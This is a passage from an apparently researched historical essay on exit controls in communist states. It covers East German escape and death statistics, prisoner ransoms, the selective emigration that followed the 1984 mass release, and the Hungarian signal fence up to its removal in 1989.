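| 1961 | 8,507 | 43,117 |
| 1962 | 5,761 | 10,980 |
| 1965 | 2,329 | 9,557 |
| 1970 | 901 | 4,146 |
| 1975 | 673 | 5,338 |
| 1980 | 424 | 2,552 |
| 1985 | 160 | 3,324 |
| 1988 | 590 | 9,115 |

The yearly figures for the fortifications from 1974 to 1979 add up to 3,897, seventeen times the army's number. They include one extra month, December 1979, but that cannot account for the difference.

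The two counts probably differ because they cover different routes. The army counted only people who got over the fence on the border with West Germany. The yearly series uses a broader category, which the German version, *Statistische Aufstellung über die Zahl der Übersiedler und Flüchtlinge 1961–1990*, calls *Sperrbrecher*, or "barrier breakers". That category must include people who got into West Berlin, and it probably includes some who passed through a checkpoint in a car boot or with false papers.

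Figures from the early 1960s support this. Lüthi reports that between January 1962 and April 1965 more than 6,100 people fled across the border with West Germany and almost 2,800 into West Berlin, while over 2,700 used forged documents. The two border figures add up to about 8,900. The yearly series gives 12,608 for 1962 to 1964 alone, which is consistent with Lüthi's figures only if the series also counts other ways out.

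East German officials also missed some escapes. The MfS report on 1961 counted about 1,900 people breaking through after 13 August, compared with 8,507 in the yearly series. Different definitions may explain part of this gap too, but guards could record only the crossings that somebody noticed. The true success rate at the fence in the 1970s may therefore have been somewhat above 4.6 percent.

Lüthi's yearly figures, for which he cites the historian Jochen Staadt, are harder to reconcile. They show fewer than 100 successful escapes across both borders in 1975, over 1,400 in 1983 and fewer than 100 in 1987. A narrow count like the army's could explain the low years but not the 1983 figure, which is six times the 228 in the broader yearly series and may include failed attempts. Lüthi's total for the whole period, over 40,000, agrees with the broader series, which adds up to 40,101 by the end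 of 1988.

The yearly series is therefore more useful for tracking how escapes rose and fell, and the army study is more useful for locating where attempts failed along one border. The overall escape rate of about 35 percent is much higher than the army study's 4.6 percent, partly because the overall rate covers all the routes in the broader count rather than a single border.

The series also helps test how much the mines mattered. East Germany began removing them in 1983, when it needed West German money, and finished by 1985. If the mines had been stopping many people, escapes should have risen. Instead, they fell from 228 in 1983 to 192 in 1984 and 160 in 1985, the lowest in the series. The test is imperfect because the government let far more people emigrate legally in 1984, and some of them might otherwise have tried to escape. But the other parts of the system evidently held the border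 without mines.

### Tunnels, car boots and a balloon

People who could not get over the fence looked for other ways across. West Berlin activists dug tunnels under the border for years. Some East Germans passed through checkpoints in fake Allied uniforms or hidden in vehicles. In September 1964, a refrigerated lorry carried 14 people, including 11 children, across the border under pig carcasses.

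Many of these routes depended on escape helpers from the West. Some were relatives and friends acting for personal reasons, and an MfS report from about 1970 found 46 percent more of them than in 1968. Others worked in groups for money, and East German officials called them "human traffickers". Agreements between the two German states in the early 1970s made it easier to visit East Germany and to drive through it between West Germany and West Berlin, and the groups used this traffic to pick up passengers. According to MfS figures, in 1974 the secret police arrested 294 East Germans whom paid helpers were due to take out, about a third of all the East Germans they detained for border offences. In 1975 and 1976 the numbers were 159 and 174, about a quarter of the total each year.

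The secret police (MfS) reported investigating 781 East Germans in 1978 for trying to leave. An MfS table of their methods lists 157 who had hidden or planned to hide in a vehicle, 117 of them with paid helpers. Another 52 had forged foreign papers, and 20 had chosen a hiding place on a train. A few had planned to hijack an aircraft or take hostages. These figures cover only failures that the secret police handled themselves, so they cannot show which method worked best.

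Most of those 781 people had avoided East Germany's border with the West. According to the MfS, 511 of them (65 percent, up from 56 percent in 1976) had tried to leave through another communist country, where East Germans could travel more easily. East Germany relied heavily on its allies to stop them. The East German authorities caught 61 of the 511 at home, while the other 450 had got abroad before they were arrested, including 250 in Czechoslovakia and 151 in Hungary. The MfS noted that many of those who chose Hungary had expected a lightly guarded border. Yugoslavia was less helpful to East Germany. In 1976 the MfS recorded 67 people who had planned to leave through Yugoslavia, but no arrests there. West German diplomats in several countries also gave East Germans identity papers, money and advice.

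East Germans also tried to escape across the Baltic, but only about one in six succeeded. In 1971 a doctor swam 45 kilometres from the Rostock area towards the Danish island of Lolland before a West German yacht picked him up.

The best-known escape by air took place in September 1979, when two families, eight people in all, flew over the border in a home-made hot-air balloon. They climbed above 2,500 metres and landed near the Bavarian town of Naila. Fences, mines and dogs could not stop a balloon, so the authorities' best chance had been to catch the families while they were still sewing and testing it. The secret police (MfS) also concluded that they should prevent such escapes in advance, and an MfS paper warned of building instructions arriving by post or with visitors. By 1981 the police were looking for people with such plans. According to the MfS, investigators that year dealt with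 19 people who had planned to use balloons, 11 who had planned to fly out in home-built aircraft or a helicopter, and one with a home-made submarine. Western news coverage had given them the idea.

### Guards who fled and guards who shot

Border guards were the people best placed to escape. Lüthi reports that 10,756 members of the border forces fled between 1950 and mid-1987, almost 2,500 of them after 13 August 1961. Several thousand more tried and failed after that date, and roughly a third of attempts seem to have succeeded, compared with 4.6 percent in the army study. A guard began his shift already past the police, the residents and the signal fence, knew where the mines were, and carried a gun.

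The army tried hard to keep its border guards from escaping. It turned away recruits with close relatives in the West and posted conscripts far from home. Guards worked in twos or threes and had to stay in sight of each other. They learned who their partners would be only at the start of a shift, and commanders kept friends apart. About one officer in ten and one enlisted man in thirty informed for the Stasi. If a guard ran, his partner had orders to shoot him without warning.

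These precautions could fail when neither man wanted to shoot. In May 1969 a soldier named Jürgen Lange watched a non-commissioned officer flee across the border and decided not to fire. Lange then faced severe punishment for disobeying, so he escaped himself ten minutes later. On the other side he discovered that his rifle had been sabotaged by the officer.

The order to shoot went back to 1947, when the Soviet occupation authorities let border police fire at an escaping person if they had no other way to make an arrest. In later decades, officers repeated the order aloud at the start of each shift, telling guards to arrest or "annihilate" border violators. A 1982 law made the rules public. Guards had to call out first if the person was within 100 metres, but could fire without warning at someone farther away or already beyond the fence. Guards who stopped an escape received medals and cash,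 while those whom officers suspected of missing on purpose faced punishment. Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin, had publicly urged guards in 1962 to miss on purpose.

Hertle and Sälter explain that, in military terms, a barrier works fully only if armed guards cover it, because anyone with enough time can get over an undefended fence. East Germany's leaders also believed that only the threat of death would deter enough people. But shootings embarrassed them abroad, so they suspended the order to shoot from late 1958 to June 1960, during negotiations over Berlin, and again for short periods, such as during a French foreign minister's visit in 1985.

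The East German government wanted its citizens to be certain that guards would shoot, but it tried to limit the damage by hiding evidence of the deaths. *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989* (Hertle and Nooke, 2011) describes how the Stasi took charge of the bodies and arranged the death certificates and cremations. Soldiers moved wounded escapees in army lorries, usually without medical care, to selected hospitals rather than the nearest one. Faster treatment could have saved several of them.

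Most people who failed to escape went to prison. East Germany made about 75,000 arrests for escape attempts between 1961 and 1989, or about seven a day, and a typical sentence was one to two years.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of how many people died range from under 300 to well over 1,000, mainly because researchers disagree about whom to include. Berlin prosecutors counted 270 deaths from provable acts of violence on all of East Germany's western borders between 1949 and 1989, including 33 from mines. A police unit that also included well-founded suspicions counted 421. The Working Group 13 August, which runs the museum at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin, published a figure of 1,135 in 2005, which covered every death since 1945 connected with an escape or the border. Hertle and Sälter criticise the group's methods. Until 2001, more than a fifth of its published total consisted of lump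 sums with no individual cases listed.

Two later projects checked the cases one by one. For the Berlin Wall, Hertle and Nooke investigated 575 deaths and suspected deaths and confirmed 138. Chronik der Mauer (2020) raised the figure to 140. The original 138 were 100 people trying to escape, 30 other civilians and eight border guards. The other civilians included five children who fell into a border canal from the West Berlin side and whom nobody could rescue. Hertle and Nooke left out at least 251 travellers, most of them elderly, who died at Berlin checkpoints, mainly of heart attacks.

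Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin investigated 1,492 suspected cases linked to the border with West Germany and counted 327 deaths. They rejected the Working Group's figure of 780 because it included people who had survived, accidents among guards and 106 heart attacks at crossing points. Their own total is also debatable because it includes 44 guards who killed themselves for reasons connected with their service and eight former border policemen whom the authorities executed. Only 114 of the 327 are in the main category of refugees who died in the border area, although other categories also include people who were trying to get out, such as deserters. Lüthi's narrower count is at least 147 people who died trying to escape across this border.

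Whichever count is right, the number of deaths fell as the border became harder to cross. At the Berlin Wall, 119 people died up to 1975 and 19 from 1976 to 1989. Hertle and Nooke attribute much of the fall to a new electronic signal fence and closer guarding of the area in front of the Wall, which let guards catch more people before they reached the last barrier. They also think that after 1975 more people applied to emigrate and fewer risked an escape.

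The number of wounded is much less certain. Most experts put it at around 1,000, but Schmole argues for at least 6,000, largely because West German files from the late 1960s recorded five or six people wounded for every death. This calculation is bold because it applies a ratio recorded around Berlin over a few years to the whole border over four decades.

Neither of the two projects covers people who drowned in the Baltic or died at the borders of other communist states. In 1995 the police unit put deaths in and around the Baltic at 189, including 54 people who were still missing. According to bpb's *Todesopfer an der Grenze* (2023), a research group from three German universities has since investigated both kinds of death and is publishing its results in three books.

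## East Germany: who was allowed to leave

East Germany practised selective exit, the policy of letting some people leave, or forcing them out, while holding the rest. The government had people shot at the border, but it gave many more permission to leave. The yearly series in German History in Documents and Images adds up to 616,751 departures from 1961 to 1988. At least 382,481 people left officially, while roughly 40,000 got through the border fortifications. From 1962, the Wall's first full year, about twelve people left with a permit for every one who broke through. By the end of 1988 West Germany had also bought the freedom of 31,980 political prisoners, including 2,087 released in an amnesty in 1972.

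East Germany had the least reason to keep pensioners, since they no longer worked and the state saved a pension whenever one of them moved west. It could therefore let them visit West Germany without worrying much about whether they came back, but it seldom let people of working age go. Most people allowed to resettle in the first years after the Wall went up were of retirement age. According to Lueders's *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), a study of East German emigration and crime, pensioners still made up 40.5 percent of legal emigrants in the first half of 1983.

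### Applying for an exit permit

Younger people had a much harder time leaving. East Germany had formally accepted freedom of movement when it joined the United Nations in 1973 and signed the Helsinki Accords, a European agreement on security and human rights, in 1975. More and more citizens then applied to leave. But no East German law provided for such applications until 1983, so officials treated them as illegal, and people could go to prison for applying.

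Applicants wrote to their local council and then had to justify themselves in person. If the council saw some chance of approval, it passed the file to the local Stasi office. From there the file went through a district group and a central group to the deputy heads of the Stasi. After 1983 the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, also had to sign off on every approval. Many applicants never received a decision because officials left their files open.

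Lueders found that officials typically rejected a first application by default, to test the applicant's resolve. They showed applicants reports of miserable living conditions in West Germany and letters from refugees begging to come back. Applicants often lost their jobs or university places, and sometimes their relatives did too. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of secret police records, officials also promised applicants better housing or fairer treatment at work if they withdrew, but with little success. If people kept applying, officials threatened to prosecute them, and the Stasi often jailed them, especially if they had told anyone in the West about their case. Between 1977 and the summer of 1989, the authorities opened about 20,000 criminal investigations against applicants.

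The same authorities also wanted some applicants to leave. Mielke's order of March 1977 on preventing and combating exit applications allowed officials to approve people whose continued presence they considered a danger. One young preacher, who held pacifist services and criticised pollution in his sermons, received permission after only five months. He believed the state preferred to see him go.

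People who had applied to leave East Germany tried to make themselves unwelcome so that the state would expel them. They resigned from official organisations, refused to vote and tied white ribbons to their car aerials. In the early 1980s, applicants in Jena dressed in white and stood in a circle in a public square, and people in other cities copied them. The Stasi repeatedly arrested the protesters, so an applicant had to risk prison to cause enough trouble to be worth expelling.

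### Buying prisoners out

Some prisoners could leave East Germany because West Germany paid for their release. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Kolbe family from Dresden tried to escape through Czechoslovakia in October 1973. The parents went to prison. West Germany bought their freedom in May 1975, and their two sons joined them four months later.

The churches arranged the first prisoner releases. *Freikauf politischer Haeftlinge 1963 1989* (Raschka 2003) recounts that the trade began with 15 prisoners exchanged for three railway wagons of potash. The churches had freed about 100 people by 1963, but could not afford to continue alone and turned to the West German government. At the end of that year, the government paid cash for eight prisoners, at 40,000 Deutschmarks (DM) each. Officials set later prices case by case until 1977, when the two sides agreed on a flat price of 96,000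 DM per prisoner.

After the first deals, West Germany paid the ransom mostly in goods. According to Koch's *Die Rolle der Kirchen im deutsch-deutschen Häftlingsfreikauf*, the Protestant church had been shipping raw materials and other goods to East Germany since 1957, and the East German government credited their value to the eastern churches in its own currency. From 1964 the church's welfare agency in Stuttgart used the same procedure to deliver the ransom. West Germany did not recognise East Germany as a state at the time, so from 1965 the West German negotiator, the lawyer Jürgen Stange, formally represented the churches. He dealt with Wolfgang Vogel, an East Berlin lawyer who had worked secretly for the Stasi. The lawyers passed on lists of names, and the East German authorities decided whom to sell. The goods included fruit, and East Germans called the lawyers "orange boys", according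 to the Goethe-Institut's *Negotiations in the shadows*.

Historians disagree about who proposed the trade. Jan Philipp Wölbern argues that East Germany offered its prisoners because it was short of foreign currency. He relies on a Stasi note that dates the first meeting between Vogel and the church's lawyer to October 1963. Koch thinks the note is wrong because four people involved remembered or supported an earlier approach by the church in 1962. *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik*, a collection from the German federal archives, lists a Stasi report from January 1963 in which Vogel described a businessman's offer of goods for prisoners. The report makes it more likely that the idea came from the West, though not necessarily from the church.

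The releases were discreet. *Political Prisoners for Sale* (Young and Smardz, 1983), a Newsweek article, describes police putting prisoners on a bus at the Stasi prison in Karl-Marx-Stadt and driving them to a deserted crossing. There the guards got off, and a new driver fitted West German number plates and drove on. West German officials were reluctant to discuss the arrangement even with their allies. *Inner German Consultations* (Lever, 1979), a British Foreign Office note, records them admitting that they had bought some 11,000 prisoners since 1970. The yearly series closely matches this figure, with 11,092 for the 1970s, excluding the amnesty.

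By the end of 1989, West Germany had ransomed 33,755 prisoners and paid a total of 3.5 billion DM. At 40,000 DM per prisoner before 1977 and 96,000 DM afterwards, the total would have been only about 2.4 billion. Some early prices may have been higher, but West Germany also paid for people who were not in prison. The World's *During the Cold War, buying people from East Germany was common practice* (2014) quotes a journalist's figure of 250,000 relatives. That would be about two-thirds of all legal emigrants, which looks too high. One estimate is that ransom played a part in about 5 percent of successful emigrations, and payments appear in only about 2 percent of a sample of East Berlin application files.

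One objection to the trade was that it rewarded a government for imprisoning people. In an interview reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, the West German diplomat Hans Otto Bräutigam was asked about a similar point. He answered with a story about Egon Franke, a former minister responsible for relations with East Germany, who had spent six years in Nazi prisons and a concentration camp. Asked the same question, Franke replied angrily that nobody had bought any prisoners free then. That is a strong reason to pay for the release of someone already in prison, but the payments still give the government an incentive to imprison more people.

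### Who got permission

In a 2023 study in *International Organization*, three political scientists tested how East Germany chose its emigrants. They started with a list of 27,856 files on East Berliners who had an application to emigrate open at some time in the 1980s. They drew a random sample of 600 files, balanced by year and outcome, of which 540 turned out to be application files. German-speaking assistants read more than 20,000 pages in the archive and recorded each applicant's age, job, reasons for applying and political activity. Privacy rules barred them from copying anything.

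The researchers counted only active opposition, such as joining a protest, contacting a Western embassy, or leaving the ruling party for political reasons. They compared applicants of similar age, sex and occupation who had applied in the same year. They also adjusted for the length of each applicant's file, since officials might have found more opposition among people they watched more closely.

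The government approved 29 percent of first applications. Active opposition raised the chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, or roughly half. The most threatening kinds, such as protest or contact with Western organisations, raised it by 20 points. The effect was nearly three times as large among people applying for at least the fourth time as among first-time applicants. Wanting to join relatives made little difference with the other factors held constant.

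Opponents were also more likely to be punished for applying. The Stasi put under surveillance or imprisoned 58.7 percent of first-time applicants, and active opposition raised the risk by 15.5 percentage points. The researchers argue that approval and punishment worked together. If protest had brought a quick exit permit, anyone who wanted to leave could have pretended to be a dissident. Punishment discouraged people with milder grievances from applying, so those who still applied were the determined opponents the government most wanted to lose.

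Applicants over 60 had a better than 60 percent chance of getting permission to leave, compared with about one in four for everyone else. Professionals were less than half as likely to get it as unemployed applicants. Officials refused medical staff on the grounds that patients would suffer. They also punished professionals less, presumably to keep them working.

The findings on opposition are fairly secure. Opponents were still more likely to be approved when the analysis excluded 1984, the year of a mass release, or 1989, when the state was collapsing. The result for professionals is less secure, because only about 5 percent of the applicants were professionals and the estimate comes from a four-step scale of occupations. Education and industry had no clear effect of their own. The sample comes entirely from East Berlin, where open dissent was especially embarrassing, and officials elsewhere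 may have chosen differently.

### The mass release of 1984

In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany offered two loans of 1 billion DM each on several conditions, including easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed for concessions. In September the East German government published a regulation that let citizens with family abroad apply to leave. Applicants claimed even very distant relatives, and first applications rose from an average of 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984.

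Lueders calculates that total emigration from East Germany in 1984 and 1985 was 65,200 higher than the average before the reform. The yearly series for departures to the West shows a smaller increase, with about 35,000 more legal emigrants than at the 1980 to 1983 rate. Both show an exceptional release. Three-quarters of those who left in the first half of 1984 were of working age. The authorities hoped to get rid of "enemies, criminal elements, and other incorrigibles" and to end the demand for emigration.

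Lueders tested whether this worked using data from eight years between 1976 and 1989 in East Germany's central crime database, which included attempts to leave illegally and even preparations for them. He used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. Suppose border crimes rise from 10 to 30 in a county that many people have left, and from 10 to 18 in a county that few have left. The method assumes that both counties would otherwise have followed the same trend, so the estimated effect of the departures is 20 minus 8, or 12 additional crimes.

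Lueders divided the counties into two halves by their emigration rate in 1984 and compared the changes in each. In the half with more emigration, the estimated effects were:

| Outcome | Change relative to the other half |
|---|---|
| All crimes | No clear change |
| Ordinary crimes, such as theft | Down 9.2% |
| Border crimes | Up more than 200% |
| Other political crimes | No clear change |
| Petitions about exit visas | Up 51.4% |

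The release increased border crimes only after a delay. In 1985 they were about 15 percent lower than the comparison predicted, which suggests that the release had briefly removed many of the people most likely to try to escape. They rose sharply from 1987. Nationwide, the number of people recorded for border crimes rose from about 5,000 a year before the release to more than 13,200 afterwards.

The fall in ordinary crime disappears when Lueders adjusts for population, so the counties may have had less crime only because they had fewer people. The rise in border crime remains after that adjustment. Stricter policing is unlikely to explain it, since successful illegal departures also rose, from an average of 3,450 a year in 1976–83 to 5,550 in 1984–88, according to West German figures. Lueders had only three earlier years of crime data for comparing trends in the two groups of counties, but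 their border crime trends were similar in those years.

He offers two reasons for the rise. Emigrants gave the people they left behind a contact in the West, and neighbours learned from their departure that defying the state could earn a permit. The archives contain many examples of applicants who repeatedly broke the law to force the government to release them. But the crime figures don't show how many people approached the border to win a permit and how many hoped to get across. In the study of 540 applications, an earlier escape attempt made no clear difference to approval, although open opposition did. The best-supported conclusion is that the state rewarded defiance, much of which it had made a crime, and that letting some people go made others want to follow.

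### Why a ruler might let people go

Letting some people leave gave East Germany's leaders advantages that a closed border could not. It removed critics more cheaply than prison did, and the departures of 1984 weakened opposition groups for a time. Mielke told other Stasi leaders that political prisoners were a nuisance and ate the state's food. "I have to think economically for our country!" he said. Because people had to apply for permits to leave, the police could also find opponents who had kept quiet until then. The government could also trade departures for goods and loans.

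The drawbacks of letting people leave emerged more slowly. An internal report estimated that every approved exit produced one or two new applicants. The government cut approvals after 1984 and ran a media campaign against emigration, yet still received 43,200 applications in 1987. Skilled workers left, and some emigrants joined Western organisations that helped others leave. A ruler who starts letting people leave may find it hard to stop without disappointing thousands who have already declared that they want to go.

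A government that could stop every escape might still prefer to let selected people leave, and it would be in a better position to do so. If nobody could leave without permission, a permit would be worth more to the applicant and a prisoner's release worth more to a foreign buyer. The government would also lose fewer doctors and engineers to escape, and could limit departures to people it did not need. Selective exit works only if another country will take the emigrants, as West Germany did automatically. It is also riskier for a government that is hiding a famine or death camps.

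On the night of 9 November 1989, East German officials were still trying to choose who could leave. Crowds had gathered at the Berlin Wall because they mistakenly believed that anyone could now cross. The commander of one checkpoint received orders to pick out the more aggressive people, take their names and let them through with a special stamp that would bar them from returning.

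## Hungary and Czechoslovakia: an alarm fence beside a deadly one

Hungary and neighbouring Czechoslovakia began the Cold War with much the same border defences. In spring 1989, Hungary began taking down the fence on its border with Austria, although the fence had been stopping more than nine in ten people who tried to cross. East Germans had already been leaving through Hungary for two months when crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall that November. Czechoslovakia kept a far deadlier border until December.

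### How the two borders diverged

Hungary closed its 356-kilometre border with Austria in November 1947, and Czechoslovakia closed its borders with Austria and West Germany during the communist coup of February 1948. By the mid-1950s, Lüthi writes, the two countries' barriers looked alike, with barbed wire, a line of watchtowers and a restricted zone behind them. Both governments had laid mines, and Czechoslovakia had added three rows of electric fence carrying 5,000 volts.

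Czechoslovakia's mines were so poorly made that they killed its own guards, and it cleared them in the summer of 1956. Hungary removed its mines at about the same time, and the number of people escaping to Austria rose from 200 to 1,000 a month. The Hungarian revolution broke out that October, the guards left their posts, and 163,000 people had fled to Austria by the end of the year. In the spring of 1957 the new government laid 800,000 mines. Rain washed some of them into Austrian vineyards, and Time reported that a stray cat or a quick thaw could set them off.

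Hungary then had more reason than Czechoslovakia to relax its border controls. Austria had become neutral in 1955, and Hungary wanted Austrian tourists and trade, while Czechoslovakia also faced West Germany, a member of NATO. *Vom Ausbau bis zum Abbau* (Slachta, Orgoványi and Tóth, 2020), a history of the Hungarian border, reports that in 1961 the heads of Hungary's interior ministry concluded that the order to shoot was hurting the country's reputation more than the number of refugees could justify. The government also began to let people travel, and issued over 200,000 passports and exit visas within two years. Thousands of these travellers stayed in the West, which worried the leadership, but the government did not reverse the policy.

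Czechoslovakia was also letting more people travel by the mid-1960s, but the Soviet-led invasion of August 1968 ended this. Within a week Moscow had made the Czechoslovak government promise to rebuild its passport and border controls. Soviet troops manned the western border themselves for about two months.

### Czechoslovakia's electric fence

Czechoslovak law treated leaving without permission as a crime against the state. According to Skrejpkova's *Limiting the Right to Freedom of Movement*, the 1950 criminal code set a prison term of one to five years for anyone who left without permission or ignored an official summons to come home. From 1961 a court could confiscate the person's property instead, and anyone who organised an escape faced three to ten years in prison. Courts tried emigrants in their absence, so they risked arrest if they returned. The government still wanted some of them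 back, and nine presidential amnesties covered people who had left. Four had conditions, chiefly that the person return by a deadline.

In 1951 the government put 3,000 professional soldiers and 13,500 conscripts on the border and cleared everyone out of a strip 2 kilometres deep. The guards could shoot if they had no other way to stop someone. At least 281 people died trying to leave between late 1948 and 1989:

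| Cause of death | People |
|---|---|
| Shot | 145 |
| Electrocuted by the fence | 96 |
| Suicide after arrest | 16 |
| Drowned | 11 |
| Other | 13 |

Another 50 bodies washed up on the Austrian side of border rivers. The electric fence, which the government took down in 1966, killed a third of the 281 even though it stood for less than half of the period. Even more guards died, at least 584, including 243 in accidents and 185 by suicide.

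Over 171,000 people left Czechoslovakia without permission in those four decades, and the authorities arrested almost 49,000 who tried. The resulting escape rate of 78 percent overstates how easy the border was to cross, because the 171,000 include people who went abroad legally and stayed there. After the 1968 invasion, for example, over 4,000 people left illegally, while many more did not come back from trips to the West.

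Some people got through the fortifications by force. In the early 1950s a train with disabled emergency brakes ran through a border station into Bavaria. Of the 109 people on board, 38 asked for asylum and the rest went home.

### How the Hungarian signal fence worked

On 11 May 1965 Hungary's ruling Politburo decided to replace the mines with a Soviet signal fence, the SZ-100. The army needed about five years to dig up more than a million mines, because bushes had grown over them. The new fence was complete by 1970 or 1971.

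Hungary had tried simpler alarms before. The CIA's *1. Radio Jamming Station 2. Border Security Flares* (1953) describes tripwires about 20 metres inside the border near Sopron. A person leaving the country set off a green flare, and a person entering set off a red one. The tripwires were so close to the border that guards had almost no time to react, and they often assumed an animal had set off the flare.

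The SZ-100 gave the guards more time because it stood well inside Hungary. It was a fence strung with copper wires that carried a low voltage. Slachta and colleagues put it several hundred metres from the border, while the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary Tears Down Section of ‘Iron Curtain’* (1989) put it 1 to 1.5 miles back on the Danube plain. Disturbing the wires set off an alarm in the nearest guard post, and the fence's separate sectors presumably showed the guards where to go. They sealed off the ground on both sides of the fence, which they crossed through special gates, and tried to catch the person before the border. Someone walking at 4 kilometres an hour would need about seven minutes to cover 500 metres, and over half an hour to cover a mile and a half. The border twisted so much that some people reached Austria, walked back into Hungary by mistake and found the guards waiting.

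The guards also kept a raked strip beside the fence, as the East Germans did. In 1974 a district commander ordered patrols to check the strip and the fence after daybreak and again before dark, and had soldiers practise reading tracks two or three times a week. The order emphasised places where someone might get past without setting off the alarm. In the border villages, residents had instructions to report strangers, and a network of informers operated until 1989.

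Hungary's restricted zone shrank from 15 kilometres to 2, according to Slachta and colleagues. Lüthi writes that the signal fence allowed Hungary to abolish the zone, which seems to be an overstatement. Sallai, a retired border guard colonel, writes in *Vasfüggöny a magyar államhatár mentén* that the fence also left 33 villages shut in on its Austrian side, and that both residents and visitors needed a permit to enter them. The government lifted these rules only in August 1989.

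### How many people got through

Lüthi reports that the system stopped 92 to 95 percent of the 400 to 1,000 escape attempts made each year between 1970 and 1988. At those rates, between 20 people (5 percent of 400) and 80 people (8 percent of 1,000) would have got across each year, or about 400 to 1,500 over the 19 years.

An escape rate of 5 to 8 percent is close to the 4.6 percent that the East German army found on its mined border with West Germany in the 1970s. The comparison is rough because the East German figure includes everyone arrested in the restricted zone, and it is unclear whether the Hungarian one does. Slachta and colleagues warn that nobody knows exactly how many people escaped, were caught or died on the Hungarian border. The Hungarian percentages probably come from the guards' reports, which would miss unnoticed crossings, as East Germany's did. Even so, the figures suggest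 that Hungary's unmined border stopped people about as effectively as East Germany's mined one.

It also killed far fewer people. Guards shot nine people dead in those 19 years, or roughly one for every 800 to 2,100 attempts. No reliable count exists of deaths in Hungary's minefields, so the size of the improvement is unknown. New rules on shooting also helped. From 1964 guards had to aim to disable an escaping person rather than kill, and from 1984 protecting life took priority over making an arrest. A signal fence makes such rules easier to follow, because guards who have time to surround someone have less need to shoot. Even so, more than nine out of ten people who tried to cross the border failed.

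### False alarms and worn-out guards

Sallai writes that border crossers caused only a small share of the alarms, which could number in the hundreds or even thousands a year at a single guard post. János Székely, the commander of the border guard, recalled that by the late 1980s birds, game and gusts of wind were setting off the alarm as often as three or four times a day. At that rate a post would have had over 1,000 alarms a year, more than the number of escape attempts along the entire border.

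The engineers tried to reduce the false alarms by fitting a device called a "Bulgarian slat" to keep small animals off the wires, and by extending the game fences to run without gaps on both sides. In 1987 the border guard reported that the great majority of signals still came from animals, weather and technical faults.

The guards had to investigate every alarm. This avoided the weakness of the 1953 flares, which men could ignore, but it repeatedly woke conscripts for nothing. The 1987 report said that the broken rest was wearing them down physically and mentally and damaging their health. The system could detect people reliably only as long as tired soldiers kept treating each alarm as real.

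### The decision to remove the fence

In October 1987 Székely proposed scrapping the signal fence. In his report, which Sallai and Szabó quote in *A határőrség igazgatása*, he predicted that illegal crossings to the west would increase. He wanted new equipment to help the patrols but could not say what it would cost, because nobody yet knew what it would be. In 1988 the border guard's head of finance wrote that the fence was uneconomic to run and would need complete renewal within a year and a half.

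By then the fence had lost its main purpose. Hungarians had been able to visit Austria without a visa since 1979, and from January 1988 they could apply for a passport valid worldwide. Foreigners, mainly East Germans and Romanians, made up over 90 percent of the people the guards caught in these years.

Miklós Németh became prime minister in November 1988, when Hungary had the highest debt per head in Eastern Europe. The Budapest Business Journal's *30 Years of Freedom* retells his story of finding a line in the draft budget marked only with a secret code. He asked the interior minister about it, learned that it was for rebuilding the border fence, and deleted it. Németh also described refusing the money in an interview published by the National Security Archive. The story flatters him, but the border guard's own papers confirm that the fence needed expensive work and show that its commander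 had wanted to be rid of it a year earlier.

The Politburo approved the fence's removal on 28 February 1989, with a deadline of 1 January 1991. The border guard's staff warned in March that without the fence, nothing would physically stop people from approaching the border, and it would be harder to prove that anyone found there had meant to cross. Work began quietly that month near the village of Rajka. On 2 May officers showed the dismantling to the world's press and put the cost at $700,000 to $800,000. One officer said Hungary had not consulted its allies. When the Hungarian and Austrian foreign ministers came to cut the fence on 27 June, so little of it was left that someone had to put up new barbed wire for them.

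### From the picnic to the Berlin Wall

Removing the fence did not open the border, and Hungarian guards kept arresting East Germans through July and August and sent some home. But tens of thousands of East German tourists were refusing to leave Hungary, and the guards were losing control. Near Rábafüzes, 70 to 80 people got out of a convoy of about 16 cars and ran into Austria, almost knocking over the patrol.

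On 19 August Hungarian and Austrian activists held a "Pan-European Picnic" near Sopron, where officials had agreed to open a border gate briefly. East Germans rushed through it. Sallai and Szabó put their number at about 300, though others put it at over 900. Two days later an East German died when a guard's gun went off during a scuffle on the border. The commander then suspended the use of firearms.

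Hungary had an agreement with East Germany not to let East Germans leave for third countries. After talks with West Germany, the Hungarian government suspended that part of the agreement and opened the border to East Germans at midnight, at the start of 11 September. Németh later said he had not wanted to wait for the autumn weather. According to East German secret police files cited by Slachta and colleagues, 14,000 people had left by 16 September and 17,500 by 20 September. More East Germans kept arriving in Hungary through Czechoslovakia, many of them illegally, and several died trying to swim the Danube or the Ipoly, the rivers on the Czechoslovak-Hungarian border.

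Thousands of other East Germans took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague. From 3 November Czechoslovakia let East Germans travel straight on to West Germany, so they could get around the Wall by crossing into a neighbouring country. The Wall opened six days later. West German television had shown viewers in the East the opening of the Hungarian border, and the Bundestag's *Die Öffnung des Eisernen Vorhangs in Ungarn vor 25 Jahren* credits those pictures with helping to set off the East German protests. Czechoslovakia's communist government collapsed soon afterwards, and the interior ministry cancelled all its travel bans.

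### Why East Germany depended on its allies

East Germany's fortifications faced west, but its citizens could take holidays in other communist countries. Hungary's border with Austria was therefore part of the barrier that kept East Germans in. Someone who could travel to several borders could choose the easiest one to cross. Most of the would-be escapers whom the East German secret police investigated in 1978 had tried to leave through an allied country.

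Other communist governments had the same problem. Czechoslovakia began to fortify its border with East Germany in 1953 because its citizens were escaping through East Berlin to West Berlin. While each government wanted to hold its own people, also guarding the border for its allies cost little extra. By 1989 Hungary was letting its own citizens leave, so keeping the border closed would have meant rebuilding an expensive fence mainly to hold other countries' people, and damaging its relations with the West. The Soviet Union had used troops in 1968 to make Czechoslovakia close its border again, but under Gorbachev it did not intervene.

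East Germany could have stopped its citizens from going to Hungary, but that would have taken away one of the few foreign holidays they had. It could not make the Hungarians guard the border. The head of East Germany's border troops planned a visit to check whether they still were, and the post commander at Rábafüzes had to prepare a reassuring report for him. The East Germans called off the visit because of tension at home.

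## Eritrea: harsh exit laws and officials who sell passage

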